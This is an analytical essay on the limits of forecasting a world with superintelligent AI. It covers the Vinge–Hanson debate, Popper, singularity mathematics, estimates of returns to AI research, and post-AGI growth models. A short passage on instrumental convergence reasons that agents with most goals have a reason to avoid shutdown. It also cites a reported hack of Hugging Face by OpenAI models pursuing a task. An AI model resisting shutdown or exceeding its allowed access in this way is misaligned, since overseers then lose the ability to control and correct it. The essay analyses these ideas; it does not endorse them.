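Suppose a smarter mind has one of three goals, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and achieves whatever it aims at 90% of the time. The outcome it would pursue under the most likely goal then has a probability of at least 45%. This is still a forecast, though about as uncertain as one for a close election. Nielsen made a similar point about the word "unknowable". Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could say that he very probably would. A future is completely unpredictable only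 if there is no reason to think any possibility more likely than another.

The calculation is useful only if the list of goals includes the real one. In 1998, Bostrom argued that it might be possible to draw up such a list. People will create the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it, and it will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. He thought there were probably only a few sets of values that the most influential people of the time were likely to hold, so the future would follow one of a small number of "tracks", each leading to the world that one set of values ranks highest.

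Bostrom acknowledged that even if people knew a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, they might not be able to work out what physical arrangement of matter would do that, or imagine what living in such a world would be like. The bigger weakness is his assumption that nobody makes a serious mistake. If developers aim for one goal and accidentally produce another, a list of the values that influential people hold won't include it. Bostrom later wrote a book, *Superintelligence*, largely about how easily this could happen.

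An observer can infer some things about an intelligent agent without knowing its goal. In the LessWrong article's example, people find a huge alien machine. They might infer from its metal pipes that the builders needed something that would keep its shape, or from its superconducting cables that the builders needed to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as obtaining energy, which is known as instrumental convergence. But somebody forecasting in 2026 has no machine to examine and must also guess what the agent would build, and instrumental convergence does not indicate what the agent will eventually do with the energy.

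When agents compete under Vingean uncertainty, people can predict the result only if one agent is clearly stronger. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, a spectator knows what both sides are trying to do but has no idea which will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player would guess the same next move for either of them but would still bet on Kasparov. If Mr. G were as good as Kasparov, the weak player would have no reason to bet on either.

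Even so, the spectator can predict that neither copy of Deep Blue will give away its queen for nothing. Bostrom expected that if many independent agents were competing, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. For example, a seller that charges far more than its rivals for the same thing will lose its customers, whether it is a person or a superintelligence. An outsider can therefore predict what competitors must do to stay in the competition more easily than who will get what they are competing for, so these predictions are not much help to people who want to know who will be in charge in 2040.

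### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge liked to say that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. If so, even the rough predictions above might be impossible, because goldfish know nothing about human goals. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied to a similar comparison with insects in an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably don't understand anything in the way people do, so he asked whether the simple model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works when it deals with humans.

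Finney thought a butterfly's simple model of people worked quite well. The butterfly flies away from large animals, including people, which is useful because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well living alongside humans. None of these insects can predict much of what people do, but their simple models let them predict the parts that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might similarly be able to predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding it.

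Insects got their models by trial and error, which weakens this reply. Those that fled from large animals were more likely to survive and breed. Their behaviour works around people partly because it worked around other large animals, and partly because cockroaches and lice have had thousands of generations to adapt to human homes and bodies. People would have to predict superhuman minds before meeting any. Insects are also bad at predicting anything new that people do, such as building a motorway across a meadow.

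Hanson thought the comparison with goldfish was wrong in a more basic way, because it treats intelligence as a scale on which each creature is baffled by those far above it. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, thanks to general language, and have already worked out a good deal about how many kinds of minds could function. He saw no reason why the workings of a more capable mind couldn't be explained to us. Even if an explanation were too complicated for one person, a group might manage it, as groups already run systems that no single member fully understands. Damien Sullivan, another participant, compared the gap between humans and superhumans to the gap between computers with different amounts of memory, rather than the gap between a computer and a wristwatch.

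This is a good case against the claim that people could never understand a superintelligence, but forecasting is harder than understanding. A person could follow all of Deep Blue's calculations and still take 1,900 years to work out its next move. People may also understand an invention once somebody explains it, but have no chance of predicting it.

In an earlier message, *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) put the burden of proof on believers in a special limit on prediction. Later dates are always harder to predict than earlier ones, so he wanted to hear why there should be a particular date after which prediction gets harder than the passage of time explains. He was replying to someone who had said that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something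 incomprehensible. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, complained that people used the word "unknowable" to end any inquiry into the future, as believers do when they call something the will of God. Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't know what their actions would do. His argument doesn't prove the thesis false, but anyone who works to make superintelligence safe is assuming that the strong version of it is wrong.

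In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a less dramatic picture more plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but its intuition would be extraordinarily good because a vast amount of unconscious processing would support it, much as people rely on mental processes they don't notice. He also thought speculating about superhumans was worthwhile, and a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it.

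Hanson was mostly satisfied. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable" and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real disagreement was about how fast things would change. By mid-September he was more frustrated, and complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because Vinge still claimed that progress would become harder to understand as well as larger. But he never said how much harder, so it is difficult to imagine what evidence could count against his claim.

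Michael Lorrey, also on the list, suggested that the limit would keep moving. As people enhanced their own intelligence they would see further ahead, so nobody would ever reach the singularity. Vinge agreed that somebody who became greater than human would see it as a horizon. He preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that someone who had changed so much would still be the same person. Both views make the limit depend on who is predicting. A forecaster who is much smarter than today's humans, or has much better tools, might predict things about 2040 that nobody can predict in 2026.

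### Popper on future knowledge

Missing knowledge can make the future unpredictable even if intelligence never changes. An 11th-century householder who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. Arbital's article on uncontainability points out that a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to him, because he didn't know the physics that makes it work. The people who invented air conditioning knew that physics, but they were no smarter by nature than he was.

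The philosopher Karl Popper had built a general argument on this fact in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), decades before Vinge wrote about the singularity. He was arguing against the belief, which he found in Marxism, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history.

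The argument depends on the claim that knowledge can't be predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. Someone who could state today exactly what a physicist will discover in 2036 would have made the discovery today. Popper's reasoning closely resembles the argument about Deep Blue, in which anyone who can predict a move can play it. But his argument doesn't require one mind to be smarter than another. It applies to a society of equals predicting itself, and it would apply to a superintelligence too.

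If Popper is right, the limit on prediction applies to all history that depends on new knowledge. People in 1926 could not have predicted the discoveries that shaped the following century, but nobody calls 1926 a singularity. If smarter minds made discoveries faster, the same limit would apply to nearer dates. This supports Hanson's view that prediction gets steadily harder, with no date after which it becomes impossible.

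Popper thought some predictions about society were possible. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage from his preface that limits the conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Popper thought most scientific predictions were conditional in this way. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human society is none of these.

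Taken strictly, Popper's argument applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive as much as to forecasts of what happens next. Building AGI may require new ideas, and nobody can say now what they will be. Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend can change whenever the conditions behind it do. The growth of METR's time horizons is a trend in this sense, and so is the growth of computing power. Popper accepted that trends could be useful in practice, but not that they could support a scientific prophecy.

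The reply to the event-horizon argument also works here. Predicting that somebody will make a discovery is easier than predicting what it will be. Moore's law held roughly for decades, although nobody at the beginning could have described the later chips. An engineer who could have described them could have built them early, but predicting the number of transistors didn't require knowing how to build them. Popper's argument is therefore strong against claims to know the content of future knowledge, but much weaker against forecasts of how quickly knowledge will grow or what people will use it for.

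### What is left of the thesis

The strong event-horizon thesis, that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable, fails. People can't name everything a smarter mind will do, but it doesn't follow that they can't predict the results. Vinge still leaned towards the strong thesis when Hanson pressed him, but he relied on intuition and had no decisive argument.

A weaker version of the claim is true. People today can't predict what smarter minds will invent, what methods they will use, or the details of the future that those minds have no reason to care about. People can predict the results that such minds aim for, but only if they know roughly what the aims are and which minds are powerful enough to achieve them.

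When people forecast what a government or a company will do, they rely on knowing roughly what human beings want, and they imagine what they would do in other people's position. Nobody in 1700 could have described a railway, but anyone who expected the people of 2000 to want food, status and healthy children would have been right. People could not think through a smarter mind's decisions in this way, and if its goals were unfamiliar, they could not rely on knowing what it wanted either. Hanson had asked why any particular date should add to the ordinary difficulty of predicting the distant future. The best answer is that on that date, beings whose aims people may not know start to make the important decisions.

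The goals of smarter minds matter more for prediction than their intelligence does. A single superintelligence with a known goal and no serious rival could make some outcomes easier to predict than they are in human politics, where nobody is strong enough to be sure of getting what they want. Several smarter minds with unknown goals would make the future very hard to predict, even if each was only slightly smarter than a person. People can't know a smarter mind's moves in advance, but they can try to find out its goals, and AI developers have some influence over those goals because they choose how to train it.

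## Runaway growth as a second limit on prediction

The speed of change could leave people unable to forecast even if nothing smarter than a human ever made a decision. This limit differs from the event-horizon thesis, which concerned who will make the important decisions. When a process speeds itself up, the equation describing it may give an infinite value on a particular date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Populations and economies can't become infinite, so the equation must fail by that date, and it can't predict what will happen instead.

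### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose a quantity *x* grows at a rate that depends on its size:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*¹⁺ᵉ

Here *k* is a constant and *e* measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. (This is not the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718.) If *e* is zero, *x* grows in proportion to its size, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If *e* is above zero, *x* grows like savings whose interest rate rises with the balance.

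Turning the equation upside down gives the time that each small increase takes. Adding up those times gives the time *x* needs to grow from its starting value *x*₀ to a larger value *X*:

*t* = (1/*x*₀ᵉ − 1/*X*ᵉ) / (*e* × *k*)

As *X* gets larger, 1/*X*ᵉ shrinks towards zero, and the time approaches a finite limit:

*T* = 1 / (*e* × *k* × *x*₀ᵉ)

So *x* passes every finite value before time *T*. If *e* is zero, growth is exponential, and the same steps give *t* = ln(*X*/*x*₀)/*k*. This time increases without limit as *X* does, so *x* does not reach infinity in finite time.

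A quantity that starts growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years if its growth is exponential. In runaway growth, each doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long as the one before. If *e* is 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third just over six, and all the doublings together take 50 years, which is when the singularity occurs. After 49 years the quantity is 50 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times under exponential growth. If *e* is 0.1, the singularity is 500 years away, although growth still starts at 2%.

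### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They accepted that crowding slows growth in most species, because animals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural dangers and might grow faster as a result. To test this, they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

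population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)⁰·⁹⁹

This is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, which corresponds to an *e* of about 1. The curve differed from the historical estimates by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The three playfully calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, their formula put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as the latest prophet of human extinction. He thought technology would keep everyone fed, but he expected people to be squeezed to death.

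| Start of | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the real population was slightly ahead of the curve. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The real population then quickly fell behind the curve, which reaches about 60 trillion people on the day before doomsday.

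The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the total did. On this curve, the yearly growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left, so it keeps rising. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. By 1987 the formula implied growth of 2.5% a year, while the population was growing at about 1.8%, but the population was far enough above the curve to stay above it for several more years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well two decades after the process behind it had changed.

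*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's omission of finite resources. Finite resources would explain why runaway growth had to end eventually, but hunger did not end it in the 1960s. For two thousand years, growth had been faster when the population was larger, until people began to choose smaller families. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and have a little over two now, mostly because more children survive, more women go to school and couples can use contraception.

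Births could not have kept up with the curve anyway. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so if each had one baby a year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula required faster growth than that from late 2022. The date was also less certain than its margin of error implied, because *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a slightly different exponent gives a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100.

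### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The same mathematics can describe AI improving AI, the process Good called an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI's ability takes 12 months to double. The better AI then speeds up research, so that every later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the fraction is 0.8, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The time for infinitely many doublings is

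total = 12 / (1 − fraction)

or 60 months in this case. The table also gives the time for ten doublings, which multiply ability by about a thousand.

| Fraction | Ten doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 54 months | 60 months |
| 0.9 | 78 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 120 months | never |

The closer the fraction is to 1, the more a small error in it shifts the predicted date. An increase from 0.7 to 0.8 delays the singularity by 20 months, and an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 delays it by five years. At 0.9, an error of 0.01 moves the date by about a year.

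Nobody could measure the fraction that precisely from a few doublings. If it is 0.85, the second doubling takes 10.2 months, and if it is 0.9, it takes 10.8. The difference is 18 days, but the singularities are 80 and 120 months away, more than three years apart. Current measures of AI, including METR's time horizons, are far too rough to detect an 18-day difference.

The predicted date of a finite milestone such as AGI shifts less than that of the singularity, but it can still shift by years. Suppose that AGI needs ten more doublings from the start of 2027, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. AGI then arrives in spring 2030 if the fraction is 0.7, in mid-2031 if it is 0.8, in mid-2033 if it is 0.9, and at the end of 2036 if progress doesn't speed up. A forecaster who is sure how much better AI has to become and how fast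 it is improving today could still be unsure whether AGI will arrive by 2035. This uncertainty begins before smarter-than-human minds exist, when AI first contributes enough to change the pace of research.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad uses von Foerster's curve as a warning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to suppose that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies there is good reason to expect the very fast, sustained growth that would have to follow. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

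One of Thorstad's main arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold. Bostrom had used the steady improvement of computers to argue that AI would get easier to improve as it became more capable. He assumed that the effort behind computers' improvement was roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that this assumption was badly wrong.

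But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports about the same ratio for computing power per dollar. If every improvement in chips had also supplied a proportional increase in research effort, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. But part of that effort was spending on equipment, which AI researchers can't supply by thinking, so the ratio for research labour alone must be lower.

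Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process *s* times and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

times as fast. If *s* is 10, that is 5.3 times, and if *s* is 100, it is 9.2 times. However large *s* becomes, the result never exceeds ten. This is a strong argument against a singularity, since a single slow step is enough to prevent one. It is a weaker argument against trouble for forecasters. Toby Ord, who also doubts that growth will head for infinity, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year.

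Physical limits will certainly stop growth at some point. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Davidson and his co-authors estimate, with large uncertainty, that better software alone could raise effective compute about a trillion-fold before reaching a limit. By their reckoning, each step from one generation of GPT models to the next took about a thousand-fold increase, so this would equal about four such steps.

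Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic. If a player's rating rises by the same number of points every year, their odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by the same factor every year, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

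The working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the abstract of the version published in a philosophy journal uses the slightly milder "undersupported" (Thorstad 2024). In the abstract of *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author answer the sceptics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair reply about forecasting too, because AI could upset most plans for the 2030s without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people.

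Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned another assumption, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. One objected that copies of the same AI all have the same ideas and blind spots. The author replied that a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava, an imaginary top researcher, would be as good as the first, and the copies could specialise and learn different things. The reader agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number but thought that a company made up only of Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that researchers can divide a project into only so many useful parts, whereas the standard models assume no such limit. Its author still thinks that automated research will probably lead to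 an explosion.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists use one number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare the feedback from better software with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the difficulty of the next, so progress speeds up. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

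The most prominent recent estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They take their values of *r* from a study of three areas of AI research, which gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas, they find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the singularity comes at 19 months by the formula for shrinking doublings.

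Those dates count from the day AI takes over all of the research, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic's AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

The range around the estimates matters more than the average. For one of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* runs from 0.73 to 2.09. With Chan and colleagues' other numbers unchanged, an *r* of 2.09 gives a singularity after about eight months, and an *r* of 1.1 gives one after five and a half years. With an *r* of 0.73, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before, and there is no singularity.

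Even the interval may be too high or too low. The data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true *r* lower. The study also used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and including them would probably raise *r*. The underlying model has described fields that grow by a few per cent a year reasonably well, but nobody has tested it at anything like the speeds in question.

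In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how this uncertainty affects the date of the singularity. As an illustration, they choose a distribution for *r* that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. In half of those cases, the singularity comes within about 17 months, but in 7% of them it takes more than ten years. The average wait is infinite because values of *r* barely above 1 produce such long delays. They stress that these numbers are not a forecast of AI.

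They also consider an observer who knows *r* exactly but can't know when each improvement will arrive. If improvements come at random, each doubles software quality, and the first takes 4.5 months on average, then the expected wait until the singularity is 19 months, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32. Once doublings take a month each on average, the range is still about two to seven months. The range narrows in months as the date approaches, but it stays just as wide in proportion to the time left.

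Recognising an explosion may take nearly as long as the explosion itself. Li and colleagues give an approximate formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. With a 5% risk of error either way, the observer would need to see about eight doublings of this kind, which would take about 17 of the expected 19 months. This estimate is for an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows what sort of acceleration to look for, but governments and the public mostly see finished products.

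In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether runaway growth has already begun, by asking if AI progress could keep accelerating after the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They roughly calculate that it could if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, and rising. The paper came out in September, before METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic, but that report doesn't settle the question because AI can make research faster without making it speed up indefinitely.

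### How long a loop takes

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way to reach a singularity. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years and that AI running on those chips takes over the work of improving them. The next doubling takes two years, but the AI then works twice as fast, so the one after takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years.

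Ord objects that the later steps would have to take minutes, then seconds, then less. He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. Human populations have a similar limit, since children take well over a decade to become parents.

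A training run for a leading AI model takes about three months. Suppose that each run doubles ability, that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long, and that no doubling can take less than three months. The minimum makes no difference for the first seven doublings, which take about four years, so measuring ability during that time would not show whether the minimum exists. Without the minimum, ability would become infinite after five years. With it, ability still grows to roughly 2,000 times its starting level by then, after about eleven doublings.

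AI companies can get around some of the delay, for example by improving a model after its main training run, but it is much harder to avoid when AI depends on new hardware. In an analysis for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it designs better chips, which manufacturers need many months to produce in quantity. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years. Leaving out regulation and war, they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% for all three. Acceleration is therefore most likely with all three loops running, but the third is the slowest to start. Davidson and colleagues consider a jump to superintelligence within hours or days very unlikely.

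A later model suggests that a little automation in the rest of the economy could be enough for runaway growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but how quickly it will do so is one of the main unknowns.

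A singularity in one measure of AI may also mean less than it seems to. Ord gives the example of a machine's average working time between mistakes, which only requires a 100% success rate to become infinite. METR's time horizon could similarly become infinite if an AI never failed at the kinds of task METR sets, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Ord thinks progress in an intelligence explosion would most likely speed up as AI takes over the research, until the feedback loops are about as short as they can get. It would then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. If he is right, forecasting would be hardest while the pace was still changing. Once the pace settled, people could extrapolate the new trend much as they extrapolate the present one, but they would have far less time to act on the forecast and would still have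 to guess where the trend would end.

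## What can still be predicted about the world after AGI

Predictions about the world after AGI generally become less secure as they become more useful. For example, a superintelligence switched on at the end of 2035 could not affect anything more than five light years away by the end of 2040. That prediction is firm even though it concerns a mind smarter than any human, but it is useless to anyone planning for 2040.

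### Physical limits and common goals

Energy use on Earth also has a limit. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at nearly 9,000 times that rate. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 460 years to match the incoming sunlight, but at 30% a year it would take only 35. Growth that fast can't last more than a few decades on Earth, however intelligent AI becomes. Computing has more room to grow. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that the world's computers can together perform at most about 10²¹ operations a second, and that this could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at tenfold growth a year, that would take 33 years. Neither limit helps much in predicting 2040, but they do rule out some of the more extreme forecasts for later in the century.

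Predictions about goals are less secure, because they depend on what kind of agent people build. Under instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, keep that goal and obtain energy. If an agent is equally likely to have any of a thousand goals, and staying switched on helps with 950 of them, a forecaster can be 95% confident that the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may have been a small, related example, since the models were apparently just trying to finish a task.

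But developers don't pick goals at random. They try to build systems whose goals are among the other 50, such as a system that finishes its task and stops, so how often they succeed matters more than how many goals there are. The argument is strongest for agents that plan far ahead, since an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes gains little from building a power station.

### Hanson's colonists

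In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson tries to predict how our distant descendants will behave without assuming anything about what most of them want. He imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", small craft that can start new colonies. If colonists differ in how they do this, and nobody can control those who are far away, after a long time the outermost colonists will be the ones who expand fastest.

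At the outer edge of colonization, an average of one seed from each colony survives to start another. If more survived, some colonists could leave earlier with fewer seeds, keep up their numbers and pull ahead, so the edge would speed up until only one did. Hanson also calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are as effective as a million seeds that are twice as tough. If the danger is the same on every stretch of the journey, doubling a seed's toughness has the same effect as halving the distance. This raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, and doubling the toughness again raises it to one in a thousand.

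Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, forecasts life in the year one million. He finds it hard to forecast technology through even a few more doublings of the economy, but he thinks a million years is long enough to assume that progress has reached hard limits. He therefore considers some features of the very distant future easier to predict than the next century. He expects frontier life to be as tough as that of wild animals, with few resources left for luxuries, but doesn't try to predict its art, its languages or the kinds of minds it will contain. He estimates a chance of 5% or more that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

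The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody coordinates. A strong central government that made all colonists behave alike could keep expansion slow, if it existed before competitive colonisation began. The size of the fastest colonists' advantage also matters. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who turn star systems into homes for happy people, and the Locusts, who care only about expanding. If launching seeds takes a tiny part of a star's resources, the Eudaimonians could expand almost as quickly as the Locusts and use the rest for good lives.

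Selection also takes time. Hanson suggests that similar reasoning could apply to companies competing over new designs, and AI systems may go through many generations in five years. But a company with a large lead, or a government that limits competition, could easily keep selection from having much effect by 2040.

### What growth models assume

Economists disagree about what happens to output and wages when machines can do most work, mainly because they make different assumptions about the last few tasks left to automate.

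Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest ones hold back everything else. They call these "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If the elasticity is one half, and tasks that earn a share *s* of all income become unlimited while the supply of the others stays the same, output is multiplied by

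1 / (1 − *s*)

Output rises by about 2% if *s* is 2%, doubles if *s* is 50%, and rises tenfold if *s* is 90%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data. They found that at a given task, machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly. If companies had automated no tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. When they ran the model forward with automation continuing much as before, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assumed the whole economy would behave like the computer industry, incomes became infinite around 2060.

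One weakness in their measurements is that they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The results have also changed between drafts. Earlier in March, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted the paper as putting output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the 29 March version, they still warn that the numbers may change.

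Restrepo's model has no permanent weak links because it assumes that computers can do every job, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is a bottleneck for growth. The economy could keep growing without the rest, such as the arts and hospitality, which he calls supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power, even if people keep some supplementary jobs.

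People would still earn wages in this economy, but no worker could earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If an AI could do an accountant's work with $12 of computing an hour, no company would pay an accountant $40. As computing expands, labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

Labour's share of income might take a while to fall. In Restrepo's model, it can't exceed people's share of all computing power, where each person counts as the computing power needed to replace them. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and gives 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, 8.3 billion people have between 83,000 and 8.3 million times the computing power of the computers. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of hardware and spending growth multiply to 3.75-fold a year. If computing power grows at that rate, computers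 would match people after nine to twelve years, and two years later labour's share could be no more than 7%. Both dates would come about five years sooner if AI needs only a thousandth of a brain's computation.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people do today, they would earn today's wages. If the rest of the economy paid less than that, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, AI companies could outbid them for it. The argument also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still lose most of their income.

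In an extended version of Restrepo's model, AI also does science. He emphasises that wages fall behind output, but his equations imply that wages keep rising, because better technology makes every unit of work more productive. If computing grows by 30% a year and technology by 10%, the equations give output growth of 40% and wage growth of 10%. He finds no growth explosion unless computing power explodes.

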